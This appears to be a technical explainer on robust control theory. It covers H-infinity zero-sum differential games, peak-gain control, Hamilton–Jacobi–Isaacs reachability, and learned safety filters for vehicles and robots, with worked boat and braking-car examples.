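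*Linear-Quadratic, Two-Person, Zero-Sum Differential Games* (Bernhard, 1979) handles such cases by writing P as ΛX⁻¹. The matrices Λ and X follow linear differential equations, so they stay finite even where P does not. A conjugate point is an isolated instant before the end of the game at which X has no inverse. In the chase along a line with c = 1/2, a conjugate point occurs one second before the end.

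With only one player, a conjugate point inside the game rules out an optimal solution. Bernhard found that a game can sometimes survive one. In his example, the gap x between a pursuer and an evader follows

dx/dt = (2 − t)u + tv

for two seconds, and the payoff is x(2)²/2 + ∫(u² − v²) dt. The pursuer's effort counts for more during the first second and the evader's during the last. The solution of the Riccati equation is

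P(t) = 1/(2(1 − t)²)

which is infinite at t = 1 but positive on both sides. Bernhard calls such a conjugate point even.

The evader could turn any gap that remains at t = 1 into an unlimited payoff, so the pursuer has to close the gap completely by then. The pursuer's gain goes to infinity as t approaches 1, but the gap shrinks in proportion to (1 − t)² when both play optimally. The pursuer's effort, which is the gain times the gap, stays finite. The value of the game is x(0)²/2.

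In the chase with c = 1/2, by contrast, P is negative at earlier times and the game has no solution there, which is the usual outcome. Bernhard's later encyclopedia article calls cases where the game still has a solution even though P becomes infinite non-generic, meaning that they depend on an exact coincidence in the plant's numbers. In practice, then, a designer can treat a P that becomes infinite as a sign that γ is too low.

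### Fixing a schedule in advance

The solutions so far let the controller respond to the state. If both players instead had to fix their inputs for the whole game at the start, a different Riccati equation would decide whether a saddle point exists. Bernhard gives it as the game's equation without the control term:

dP*/dt + P*A + AᵀP* + γ⁻²P*DDᵀP* + Q = 0

A control schedule fixed in advance cannot respond to the disturbance, so nothing offsets the disturbance's contribution. P* is therefore at least as large as P and can become infinite in games where P stays finite.

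On the continuous boat with γ² = 3, the feedback solution exists however long the game lasts. P* becomes infinite after 2.72 seconds, so fixed schedules have a saddle point only in games shorter than that. This limit arises because a steady current carries the boat away at constant speed if nobody corrects for it. The sum of the squared distances then grows with the cube of the duration, while the current's energy grows only in proportion to the duration. In a long enough game, the sum therefore exceeds the energy multiplied by any fixed γ².

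Schmitendorf showed early on that a game can have a saddle point in feedback strategies without having one in fixed schedules, according to *Open-loop and closed-loop solvabilities for zero-sum stochastic linear quadratic differential games* (2024). Sun and Yong (2014) found a similar difference in games with random noise, where a saddle point in fixed schedules requires a convexity and concavity condition, and one in feedback strategies requires a suitable solution of a Riccati equation.

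Feedback can make it harder to meet the conditions under which strategies form a saddle point. *Some thoughts on saddle-point conditions and information structures in zero-sum differential games* describes a two-stage game in which some strategies that use past observations do so only under stricter conditions than fixed schedules do.

The important case for worst-case design is the one in which the controller uses feedback and the disturbance follows a schedule. Bernhard shows that this pair is a saddle point exactly when the ordinary game equation has a solution over the whole game. For the boat that moves in steps, with γ² = 3, the schedule w(t) = 0.274 × 0.451ᵗ × x(0) does as much harm as a disturbance that responds to the boat's motion. The solution therefore still holds for disturbances such as ocean currents, which do not respond to the boat.

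### A value without an equilibrium

Mageirou's *Values and strategies for infinite time linear quadratic games* (1976) showed earlier that an infinite-horizon game can have a value even if the disturbance player's feedback law is not an equilibrium strategy.

The continuous boat shows how this happens. For γ² = 1.5, P is 1.732, and the disturbance player's law is w = 1.155x. This disturbance subtracts 2x² per second from the payoff. If the controller switches the engine off, the boat drifts away ever faster, and the growing error adds only x² per second. The payoff therefore goes to minus infinity. The controller gains by deviating, so the pair is not a saddle point.

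The disturbance player can avoid this by planning to stop. Mageirou uses the Riccati equation for games of finite length to construct strategies that come within any chosen margin of the value. In the boat example, a disturbance player who follows the optimal law for a five-second game and then stops pushing secures 99.4 percent of the value.

A similar problem arises in discrete time. Cai and Cao (2023), in *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness*, study attackers who interfere with controllers over a wireless network. They find that constant feedback laws usually achieve only the upper value, the lowest payoff that the controllers can guarantee. To fix this, they use the constant laws up to a certain time step and time-varying laws after that. The boat that moves in steps does not need this fix, because at any feasible penalty rate the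 disturbance player's total penalty stays below the penalty for the position error.

Another solution is to restrict each player to feedback laws that keep the boat stable in combination with the other player's law. The controller then cannot switch the engine off, and the original pair is a saddle point again. Wu and colleagues define the smallest feasible γ as the limit above which such a stabilising saddle point exists.

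Mageirou's finding does not weaken the controller's guarantee, because the bound on the norm uses only the half of the saddle-point condition that limits what any disturbance can achieve against the controller's strategy. With a gain of 1.732, the continuous boat's cost is at most 1.33 per unit of disturbance energy, below the design limit of 1.5.

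## What does the solution guarantee, and against which disturbances?

The game's solution keeps the energy of the penalised output z to at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance w, provided that the plant behaves as modelled and starts at rest. This bound holds whether the disturbance is random, follows a schedule or reacts to the plant. The proof for the boat only completed a square at each step, which works for any sequence of numbers w(t).

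The disturbance can be a nonlinear function of the state. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use this to treat w as the error from replacing a nonlinear plant with a linear model. For example, the restoring force on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, but a linear model uses the angle itself. The two differ by 4 percent of the angle at 0.5 radians and 16 percent at 1 radian.

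A disturbance that depends on the state may never die out. If the boat has a gain of 0.823 and the current is w = x, which gets stronger the farther out the boat is, each step multiplies the boat's distance by 1.177. The inequality still holds over any finite number of steps, with an extra term for the starting position, but both sides grow without limit. To show that the boat returns to its mooring, the designer also has to limit how strongly w can respond to the plant.

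### Stability when the model is wrong

Suppose that w comes from an unmodelled part of the plant, Δ, which responds to z. This part may be nonlinear, change over time and have a memory, but its gain is at most δ, so the energy of w up to any moment is at most δ² times the energy of z up to that moment. For the boat with γ² = 3, the bound becomes

energy of z ≤ 1.823x(0)² + 3δ² × (energy of z)

If 3δ² is less than 1, we can solve this for the energy of z:

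energy of z ≤ 1.823x(0)² / (1 − 3δ²)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how long the boat has been moving, so the total energy of z is finite and the boat must settle at its mooring.

The small-gain theorem states that a feedback loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one. So if the norm of the controlled plant is below γ, it can't be destabilised by any stable unmodelled dynamics that take z as input, act through w and have a gain of at most 1/γ. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), published fifteen years before the paper that started H-infinity control, derived stability conditions from loop gains without first assuming that the systems were linear or fixed in time.

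The boat's output z contains its position and the engine's input, so the theorem covers errors of the form w = ax + bu, where a is a current that grows with distance and b is the error in the engine's assumed strength. The gain of such an error is √(a² + b²). The regulator, whose norm is 1.90, tolerates any error gain below 0.526, and the H-infinity controller, whose feedback gain is 1, raises this limit to 0.707. If a = 0.447 and b = −0.276, the error gain is 0.526, and the regulator's boat stays wherever it is because the current and the weaker engine exactly undo each correction. Under the H-infinity controller, the boat's position error still shrinks to 0.72 of its size at each step.

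The limit is also exact for other linear plants. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves that if a plant's norm exceeds 1/m, some stable Δ with a gain below m makes the loop unstable. To construct such a Δ, an engineer finds a frequency at which the plant magnifies signals by more than 1/m and chooses a Δ that returns the signal at its original size and in phase, so that the loop sustains an oscillation at that frequency. A constant gain with a delay is enough, and the engineer can put it into a detailed simulation to see how serious the problem is.

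Shukla and Bamieh (2024), in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, warn that the small-gain theorem's name is misleading, since it applies to perturbations of any size. The theorem is conservative when both systems are known, because they can form a stable loop even when the product of their gains is above one, and an engineer can check that loop directly. The condition that this product be below one is exact only when the second system could be anything within the gain bound, as *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) explains. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends the exact condition to many nonlinear and time-varying perturbations, with a modified definition of gain.

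### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only errors that act through the channels in the model. Suppose the boat's position sensor is one step late. With a gain of 1, the boat follows x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1) and swings back and forth forever, repeating every six steps. With the regulator's gain of 0.618, the swing shrinks by 21 percent per step. So the gain of 1 tolerates larger errors of the form ax + bu but is worse at tolerating a delay. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the delay is equivalent to a disturbance w(t) = u(t−1) − u(t), whose gain of 2 is far above the limit of 0.707. A designer who expects a late sensor has to include the delay in the plant model.

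Errors in several channels can also combine to destabilise a system. NASA's lecture analyses a simplified spinning satellite with two actuators, for which the smallest destabilising Δ has a gain of only 0.0995. The satellite stays stable however strong or weak either actuator is on its own, so varying one at a time would never reveal the problem. Making one actuator 10 percent stronger and the other 10 percent weaker destabilises it. In networks of oscillators such as power grids, the location of an error also matters. Shukla and Bamieh found networks in which unmodelled dynamics at some nodes do far more damage than the same dynamics elsewhere, and their analysis implies that this contrast can grow without limit as the network grows.

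The designer also chooses weights, which specify how large the errors may be at each frequency. In another of NASA's examples, the model is accurate to 10 percent for slow signals and gets worse above 2 radians per second. A controller with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second has a weighted norm of 0.3, so it would remain stable if the errors were three times as large as assumed. A faster controller, with a bandwidth of 30, has a weighted norm of 1.42, and a Δ with a gain of 0.70 makes it oscillate, even though it looks safe by the older measure of phase margin, which is 76 degrees. If the designer had assumed an error of 10 percent at every frequency, both controllers would have had weighted norms well below 1 and been accepted.

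Linearity fails on any real boat because the engine has a maximum power. If the engine can move the boat at most one metre per step and the current is 1.2 metres per step, the boat drifts another 0.2 metres each step. After fifty steps it is 11 metres away, whereas an unlimited engine with a gain of 1 would hold it at 1.2 metres. As with a schedule fixed in advance, the cost eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the current's energy, so no γ gives a bound that holds for every disturbance.

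A linear design remains useful for small disturbances. *On a state space approach to nonlinear H∞ control* shows, roughly, that if linear feedback can achieve the level γ on the linearised plant, then feedback can achieve it on the smooth nonlinear plant, at least near the operating point. If treating the nonlinearity as an arbitrary disturbance gives a poor controller, the designer can describe the nonlinearity more precisely, as *Mixed Peak-Gain/H∞ Synthesis* (2022) does by enclosing the graph of the nonlinear function between two straight lines.

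The last premise is that the plant starts at rest. Otherwise the bound needs the extra term for the starting position. For a boat that starts ten metres out, this term allows a cost of up to 182 even without a current.

### Disturbances that never stop

A persistent disturbance such as wind has infinite energy over unlimited time, but the H-infinity norm still limits its average effect. The inequality holds over the first T steps for every T, so dividing both sides by T shows that the average of z² is at most γ² times the average of w². *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* (Pearson and Boyd, 1987) accordingly describes the H-infinity norm as the root-mean-square (RMS) gain.

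A limit on the average still allows large individual deviations. Over 10,000 steps, the RMS error can be one metre even if a single error reaches 100 metres. Huang and James (2003), in *l∞-Bounded Robustness for Nonlinear Systems*, call sums and integrals "soft" criteria, and limits that must hold at every moment "hard" ones.

In 1986 Mathukumalli Vidyasagar posed the design problem that fits hard limits. The designer knows only the largest size that the disturbance can have at any moment, and wants the output's largest value to be as small as possible. For a linear plant, let h(k) be the output k steps after a disturbance of size one that lasts for a single step. The output is then

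y(t) = h(0)w(t) + h(1)w(t−1) + h(2)w(t−2) + …

If w always lies between −1 and 1, the output can never exceed |h(0)| + |h(1)| + |h(2)| + …. A disturbance can approach this limit by taking, at each step, the sign of the h(k) that multiplies it, so that every term is positive. This sum is the peak gain, or the ℓ1 norm of h, and designing a controller to minimise it is called ℓ1 control.

### One filter, three gains

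We can compare the measures by hand for the filter y(t) = w(t) + w(t−1) − w(t−2). If w is white noise with variance 1, the three terms are independent, so their variances add up to 3 and the RMS output is √3, or about 1.73.

For the energy gain we need the frequency response. A sine wave that advances by an angle θ at each step comes out with its energy multiplied by

3 − 2cos 2θ

The squared magnitude is largest at θ = 90 degrees, where it equals 5, so the H-infinity norm is √5, or about 2.24. The peak gain is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

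One disturbance attains both of the larger gains:

w = 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, …

The disturbance repeats every four steps, the frequency that the filter amplifies most. Once the filter has settled, the output cycles through 1, 3, −1, −3. Its largest value is 3, and its average square is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If the disturbance stops after 100 steps, it has finite energy and the energy ratio is 4.96. The filter does not amplify a constant disturbance.

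The two worst-case gains are close here, but they can be far apart. Boyd and Doyle (1987) point out in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* that a filter can respond weakly at every frequency and still greatly amplify peaks. One example is a filter with 1,024 coefficients of equal size whose signs follow the Rudin–Shapiro sequence. This sequence spreads energy almost evenly over the frequencies, and the filter's peak gain is at least 22 times its H-infinity norm.

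A system's peak gain is never smaller than its H-infinity norm, and Boyd and Doyle proved that it is at most 2n + 1 times that norm for a system with n state variables. The filter has two state variables, the last two values of w, so its peak gain must lie between 2.24 and 11.2. An H-infinity design for a plant with few state variables therefore limits peaks, though loosely.

Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, use sharper bounds based on how strongly past inputs can affect future outputs. These put the filter's peak gain between 2.62 and 5.47. To compute a peak gain to any desired accuracy, they sum the first N terms of |h(k)| and apply the bounds only to the remainder. A plant whose response decays slowly needs many terms, whereas the effort of computing an H-infinity norm depends only on the number of state variables and the accuracy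 required.

### Designing for the peak

Dahleh and Pearson (1986), in *l1-Optimal-Feedback Controllers for Discrete-Time Systems*, solved Vidyasagar's problem for plants with one input and one output. Dahleh and Pearson (1987), in *l1-optimal feedback controllers for MIMO discrete-time systems*, covered plants with several inputs and outputs. They first find the best response h that any stabilising controller can produce, then construct the controller that produces it. The achievable responses are those that satisfy a set of linear equations. Finding the best one means minimising a sum of absolute values subject to these equations, which is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

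*System Level Synthesis* (2019) formulates energy-gain and peak-gain design as problems with the same constraints but a different norm to minimise. The resulting controllers look quite different, though. When the controller measures the whole state, a constant gain is enough for H-infinity control, but Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh (1991) showed in *State Feedback l1-Optimal Controllers can be Dynamic* that a controller that minimises the peak gain may still need a long memory.

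In one of their examples, the plant has three state variables and the disturbance enters together with the control. The controller cannot affect the first value of the response, so h(1) = 1. The rest must satisfy

1 + h(2)β + h(3)β² + h(4)β³ + … = 0

for both β = 0.676 and β = 0.980. These two numbers come from the plant's unstable zeros, features that a controller could cancel only with an input that grows without limit. The shortest response that satisfies both equations is 1, −2.5, 1.51. A constant gain produces it, and its peak gain is 5.01. The linear program finds a response that starts with 1 and −1.49, stays at zero for nine steps, and ends with a single value of 0.58. Its peak gain is 3.07.

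The late value helps because the two equations weight it differently. Over eleven further steps, powers of 0.980 shrink to 0.80, while powers of 0.676 shrink to 0.013. A correction at that point can therefore satisfy the equation for 0.980 while barely affecting the other. To make it, the controller must store information about the disturbance, which takes nine state variables of its own. As the second zero moves closer to 1, the best correction comes later and later, and the controller's order grows without limit. Once the zero passes 1, its equation no longer applies and a constant gain is optimal again. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh also added the control effort to the output, to check whether leaving it out had caused the odd behaviour. The optimal controller in that example still needed a memory.

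A nonlinear controller can achieve a strictly smaller peak gain than any linear one, even when the plant is linear, as Stoorvogel (1995) proved in *Nonlinear L1 optimal controllers for linear systems*. Shamma (1996), in *Optimization of the l-induced norm under full state feedback*, gave a procedure for constructing memoryless nonlinear controllers that come close to the optimum.

The game for peaks shows why linear feedback loses its special place. Huang and James replace the sum in dynamic programming with a maximum. For a boat in currents of at most one metre per step, their equation becomes

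V(x) = min over u, max over w, of the larger of |x| and V(x + u + w)

where V(x) is the greatest distance that the boat will ever reach from x. The solution is V(x) = |x| beyond one metre and V(x) = 1 closer in. Within one metre of the mooring, the only optimal input is u = −x. At three metres, though, the controller only has to avoid going beyond three, so the engine may move the boat back by anything from one metre to five.

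With a quadratic cost, each state has exactly one best input, which is proportional to the state. In this game, a whole range of inputs is equally good, so some optimal controllers cannot be written as a single gain. For instance, an engine that never moves the boat more than one metre per step is optimal. A constant gain of 1 achieves the same peak on this boat, so the nonlinear law's only advantage is that it uses less effort. Huang and James note that for larger plants their equation generally has no explicit solution, and designers have to approximate it numerically.

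### Which model fits which disturbance?

White noise is a good model for disturbances such as the electronic noise in a sensor, which aren't concentrated at any particular frequency and don't depend on what the controller does. If the designer also cares about average performance, the regulator is the natural choice.

Measuring a disturbance by its energy suits shocks that end, such as a collision or a passing wave. It also suits persistent disturbances of unknown frequency when only the average response matters. It is convenient for model errors too, because their size usually depends on how much the plant is moving. The designer can state a gain for the error without knowing its peak in advance, and only has to solve Riccati equations.

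Measuring signals by their peaks suits wind, load changes and other disturbances with a known maximum, when the output must never cross a limit. Peak gains multiply around a loop as energy gains do, so the small-gain argument also applies to them. If the boat has a gain of 1 and an unmodelled current can reach 20 percent of the boat's largest distance so far, wind of at most one metre per step can push the boat out to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 metres. Balakrishnan and Boyd give the general formula for several unmodelled parts at once.

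Peak-gain design is still used where its structure helps. *Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Lur'e Systems* (2025) uses linear programming to design feedback for plants whose state variables, such as chemical concentrations, can never be negative. *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (2025) uses a peak bound to limit the error of a simplified model, and adds a term for the initial error so the plant need not start at rest.

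A limit on the peak alone may allow disturbances that nature cannot produce. The worst pattern for the filter jumps from 1 to −1 in one step, which real wind rarely does. *On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems* (Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai) therefore limits the disturbance's rate of change as well as its size. The filter's output is w(t) plus the previous change in w. If w can change by at most 0.5 per step, the largest possible output falls from 3 to 1.5.

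## How does the game extend to nonlinear systems and safety filters?

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the value function has the form xᵀPx, so solving the game means finding the matrix P. For a nonlinear plant, the value function V(x) can have almost any shape, and a partial differential equation replaces the Riccati equation. In 1989, Joseph Ball and William Helton presented a paper connecting nonlinear H-infinity control with differential games, at the same Tampa conference as Başar.

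### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

Let the plant be

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + h(x)w

where f describes how it moves by itself, and g and h how strongly the control and the disturbance act in each state. The payoff accumulates at the rate q(x) + |u|² − γ²|w|², where q(x) is the penalty on the state.

If both players play optimally, the value at the start of a short interval equals the payoff during the interval plus the value at its end. The payoff rate and the rate at which V changes must therefore add up to zero. V changes at the rate ∇Vᵀ(dx/dt), where the gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable. This gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

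0 = min over u, max over w of [q + |u|² − γ²|w|² + ∇Vᵀ(f + gu + hw)]

The bracket curves upwards in u and downwards in w. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the players' feedback laws:

u* = −½gᵀ∇V and w* = hᵀ∇V/(2γ²)

The controller pushes the state towards lower values of V, and the disturbance player pushes it towards higher ones. With these inputs, the equation becomes

q + ∇Vᵀf − ¼∇Vᵀ(ggᵀ − γ⁻²hhᵀ)∇V = 0

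*Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation and checks it against the linear case. If f = Ax, g = B, h = D, q = xᵀQx and V = xᵀPx, then ∇V = 2Px. The two factors of 2 cancel the ¼, which leaves the Riccati equation for the continuous game with R equal to the identity. Li and colleagues consider an exact formula for V almost impossible to find for nonlinear plants.

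The order of min and max makes no difference here because no term contains both u and w. This interchangeability is called Isaacs's condition. It fails if, for example, the disturbance can reverse the boat's engine, so that dx/dt = uw and each player chooses 1 or −1. Whichever player chooses second then decides which way the boat moves, so the designer has to specify which player sees the other's choice first.

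### The dissipation inequality

Completing the square, as for the boat, gives

dV/dt = γ²|w|² − |z|² + |u − u*|² − γ²|w − w*|²

where |z|² = q + |u|². If the controller uses u*, the third term vanishes, and the last can only lower V. Over any interval, therefore,

V(end) − V(start) ≤ γ² × (energy of w) − (energy of z)

This is the dissipation inequality, which treats V as a stored quantity that the disturbance adds to and the output subtracts from. If the plant starts at rest with V = 0, and V is never negative, the inequality gives the same guarantee as for linear plants.

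A designer does not need the exact value function to obtain this guarantee. Van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, proved that a smooth, non-negative V is enough if it makes the left-hand side of the equation zero or less. For the continuous boat with γ² = 3 and a gain of 1.22, every function cx² with c between 1.22 and 6.12 satisfies this dissipation inequality. The smallest is the game's value function, which gives the largest payoff a disturbance can still obtain starting from x. The largest gives the least net energy a disturbance must supply to push the boat from its mooring to x, with the disturbance's energy weighted by γ².

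The nonlinear equation may have a solution only near the operating point. Van der Schaft's example is

dx/dt = u + xw

which could describe a boat in a current that strengthens with distance from the mooring. With q = x², the optimal law is

u = −x/√(1 − x²/γ²)

For γ = 2, the gain is 1.15 at one metre, 3.20 at 1.9 metres, and infinite at two metres. Farther out, the equation has no solution. A linear model at the mooring does not show this limit, because the disturbance has no effect at x = 0, so every γ above zero looks achievable. As γ approaches zero, the region where the nonlinear solution exists shrinks to the mooring. The linear law u = −x also satisfies the bound near the mooring, but only out to 1.41 metres for γ = 2.

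### Value functions with kinks

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient everywhere, but V often has none where the best strategy changes abruptly. Suppose a boat in a canal two metres wide heads for the nearest bank at one metre per second. If x is its signed distance from the centre line in metres, the trip takes 1 − |x| seconds. The slope of this function is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so it satisfies the equation |slope| = 1 everywhere except at the centre, where it has a kink.

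Ignoring the kink would allow wrong solutions, because any zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that reaches zero at both banks also satisfies the equation between its kinks. A viscosity solution must also meet a condition at each kink. If the kink points up, every line that touches the graph there from above must have a slope between −1 and 1. If it points down, every line that touches the graph there from below must have a slope of at least 1 in absolute value. A horizontal line touches any downward kink from below but has slope 0, so downward kinks are ruled out and only 1 − |x| remains.

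Xiao and Başar (2003) note that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations of H-infinity control do not generally have smooth solutions. The dissipation inequality still applies without smoothness. Ball and Helton (1996), in *Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton–Jacobi Equations Arising in Nonlinear H∞-Control*, use a result by Matthew James that a continuous, non-negative function satisfies this inequality exactly when it satisfies the corresponding differential inequality in the viscosity sense.

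### Reachability

A bound on energy does not tell a driver whether the car will hit a wall. Reachability analysis answers that question with a different game. The designer caps the disturbance at each moment instead of putting a price on it, and the payoff is the plant's closest approach to failure. Let l(x) be the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for collisions. The controller now maximises and the disturbance player minimises the smallest margin that ever occurs. In discrete time, the value satisfies

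V(x) = min{l(x), max over u, min over w of V(next state)}

This is Huang and James's equation for peaks with the signs reversed. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, had already used a game against bounded disturbances to construct sets in which a controller can keep a nonlinear plant indefinitely.

In continuous time, for a task of fixed length, the equation is

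min{∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇Vᵀ(dx/dt), l(x) − V} = 0

with V = l at the end. While the closest approach still lies ahead, the first entry is zero and V stays constant under optimal play. When the plant is at its closest approach, V equals l. The second entry prevents a car from erasing a collision by driving through the obstacle and out the other side.

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proved that the viscosity solution identifies exactly the states from which the disturbance player can force a failure. The disturbance player may react to the controller's current input but not to future ones. Where Isaacs's condition fails, this advantage can only enlarge the set of states marked unsafe.

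### The braking car and the safety filter

A car is s metres from a wall and approaches it at speed v. Its brakes can slow it by at most one metre per second squared. At a speed of 2, it needs v²/2 = 2 metres to stop. Now let the disturbance, perhaps a downhill slope, cancel up to half of full braking. The guaranteed deceleration falls to ½ and the stopping distance doubles to v² = 4 metres. The value function is the distance left when the car stops in the worst case:

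V = s − v²

We can check this against the equation. V has slope 1 in s and −2v in v. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, s falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate ½. So V changes at the rate −v + 2v × ½ = 0, as it should.

A safety filter supervises another controller by evaluating V at the system's physical state. In *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020), the plant may use any input while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the filter overrides the controller with the input that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. For the car, this means full braking at s = v². The rule doesn't depend on how the other controller works, so Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues could combine reachability with any learning algorithm in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

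Suppose the driver never brakes and the disturbance never appears. The filter applies the brakes four metres from the wall, but V immediately becomes positive again and the driver regains control. The filter keeps switching on and off, so the car slows at half the full braking rate on average and stops at the wall after four seconds. Continuous full braking would have stopped it in two seconds, two metres short of the wall.

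*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes such interventions as abrupt and discusses filters that adjust the task controller's input as little as possible. One way to do this is to limit how fast V may fall as it approaches zero. If the limit is V metres per second, a car at speed 2 has to start braking eight metres from the wall, with half braking at six metres and full braking at four. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a value function that permits such a decrease away from the boundary.

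The guarantee depends on the cap. If the slope cancels 60 percent of the braking, a car that starts to brake at four metres hits the wall at 0.89 metres per second. A higher cap would prevent this, but the filter would intervene earlier on every approach.

### The cost of grids

The classical way to compute V is to store it on a grid of states and work backwards from the final time. With 101 points per state variable, the grid has about a million points for three variables, a trillion for six and 10²⁰ for ten. Mitchell and colleagues report that problems with up to three variables run quickly, and that those with four or five are slow but feasible.

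Their main test was a game between two vehicles that move at fixed speed and can only steer. Each vehicle has two position coordinates and a heading, but only the relative position and heading matter, so the game needs three variables instead of six. They compared the computed boundary with about 240,000 points known from theory. The average error was below 3 percent of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell.

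They also applied the method to roughly 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California. It detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. But they warn that the numerical error can have either sign, so even a grid-based computation can mark a dangerous state as safe.

### Learned value functions

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. Training samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. It starts at the final time, where V = l, and extends to earlier times. The filter also uses the network's slopes to choose an input, so Bansal and Tomlin built the network with sine functions, which make the slopes easier to fit accurately.

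| Problem | State variables | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 16 hours |
| Two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 17 hours |
| One pursuer and two evaders | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours |

On the three-variable problem, the network misclassified 0.43 percent of states by volume. Networks with more common activation functions had mean squared errors about ten times as large. The accuracy was nearly the same on a six-variable version of the game.

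In a problem with nine variables, the network found states in which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses these states. However, there was no exact solution to compare against, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make it difficult to guarantee safety theoretically.

DeepReach requires the plant's equations. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, instead learned safety values with reinforcement learning, which can work from simulated experience. The discrete-time equation for V is awkward for learning because it has false solutions. If no margin is ever below −10, for example, V = −10 everywhere satisfies it. Discounting removes this problem. Without a disturbance, the equation becomes

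V(x) = (1 − β)l(x) + β min{l(x), max over u of V(next state)}

Each exact update now multiplies the largest error by at most β, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. *MAGICS* (2024) interprets 1 − β as the probability that the run ends at the current step.

The discount also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps later, and −1 from then on. The discounted value is 1 − 2βⁿ. For β = 0.9, this is −0.06 six steps before the failure but +0.04 seven steps before it, so the filter would mark a state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With β = 0.99, the value is negative up to 68 steps before the failure. The discount factor therefore has to be close to one, which makes learning slower.

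To include disturbances, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains a controller, an adversary and a value network together in simulated games. It ranks saved versions of the players by matching them against one another. *MAGICS* proves that a related training method converges locally, but the adversary it finds may not be the worst one possible. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this method for a robot game with 62 observed variables and 12 control inputs, which is far too large to solve on a grid.

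Some failures have no simple formula, such as a robot spilling a drink that it sees only through a camera. Latent-space filters, introduced in 2025, handle such tasks by running the game inside a world model, a network that compresses observations into a state and predicts how it will change. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how a classifier trained on examples of failure supplies the margin l, and reinforcement learning finds V from runs simulated in the world model. The filter takes over when V falls to a chosen threshold.

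A safety filter cannot predict a spill if its world model never learned that a full glass can spill. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains against an adversary that perturbs the model's predictions. It also cuts off imagined runs once they leave the region covered by the training data. This helps with the kinds of prediction errors the adversary can produce, but the guarantee still applies to the model rather than the robot.

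### Checking a learned filter

A filter can check its fallback each time it acts instead of relying on the learned value. Hsu and colleagues' filter simulates one step of the task controller followed by the learned fallback policy, which they label "untrusted". It then computes every state that the permitted disturbances could produce around this path, and approves the step only if none of those states is a failure.

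Suppose the next step would leave the car 4.5 metres from the wall at speed 2. Full braking would then stop it after two to four metres, depending on the disturbance, so the filter approves the step. At 3.9 metres the filter would reject it, because the car could need four metres to stop. A poor network makes the filter reject more steps, but it can't make an unsafe step pass the check. The guarantee holds as long as the model, the disturbance cap and the computed bounds are correct, and the car starts with a fallback that passes the check.

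Such bounds are hard to compute for a walking robot. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a match between the fallback and a learned adversary, and the filter intervenes if the fallback loses. This needs only a simulator, but it checks one disturbance rather than all of them. If the car's adversary has learned to cancel only a quarter of the braking, the filter doesn't intervene until the car is 2.67 metres from the wall. A disturbance that cancels half the braking would then make the car hit the wall at 1.15 metres per second.

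Engineers can also test a filter statistically. If 3,000 simulated runs from randomly chosen "safe" states all avoid failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it applies only to starting states and disturbances drawn as in the test. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned filter with a statistical method that adjusts a threshold as errors occur, to keep their long-run frequency near a chosen level. Individual errors can still occur, which may be acceptable if they cause unnecessary braking but not if they cause collisions.

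The most direct way to recover a worst-case guarantee is to require an inequality, as van der Schaft did for attenuation. For the car, s − 1.2v² can serve as an approximate value function. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, it rises at the rate 0.2v, so a car that starts with a positive value always stops in time. The approximation wastes some space, since it requires 4.8 metres at speed 2. The function s − 0.9v² is just as simple, but it falls at the rate 0.1v and wrongly classifies a car 3.7 metres from the wall at speed 2 as safe.

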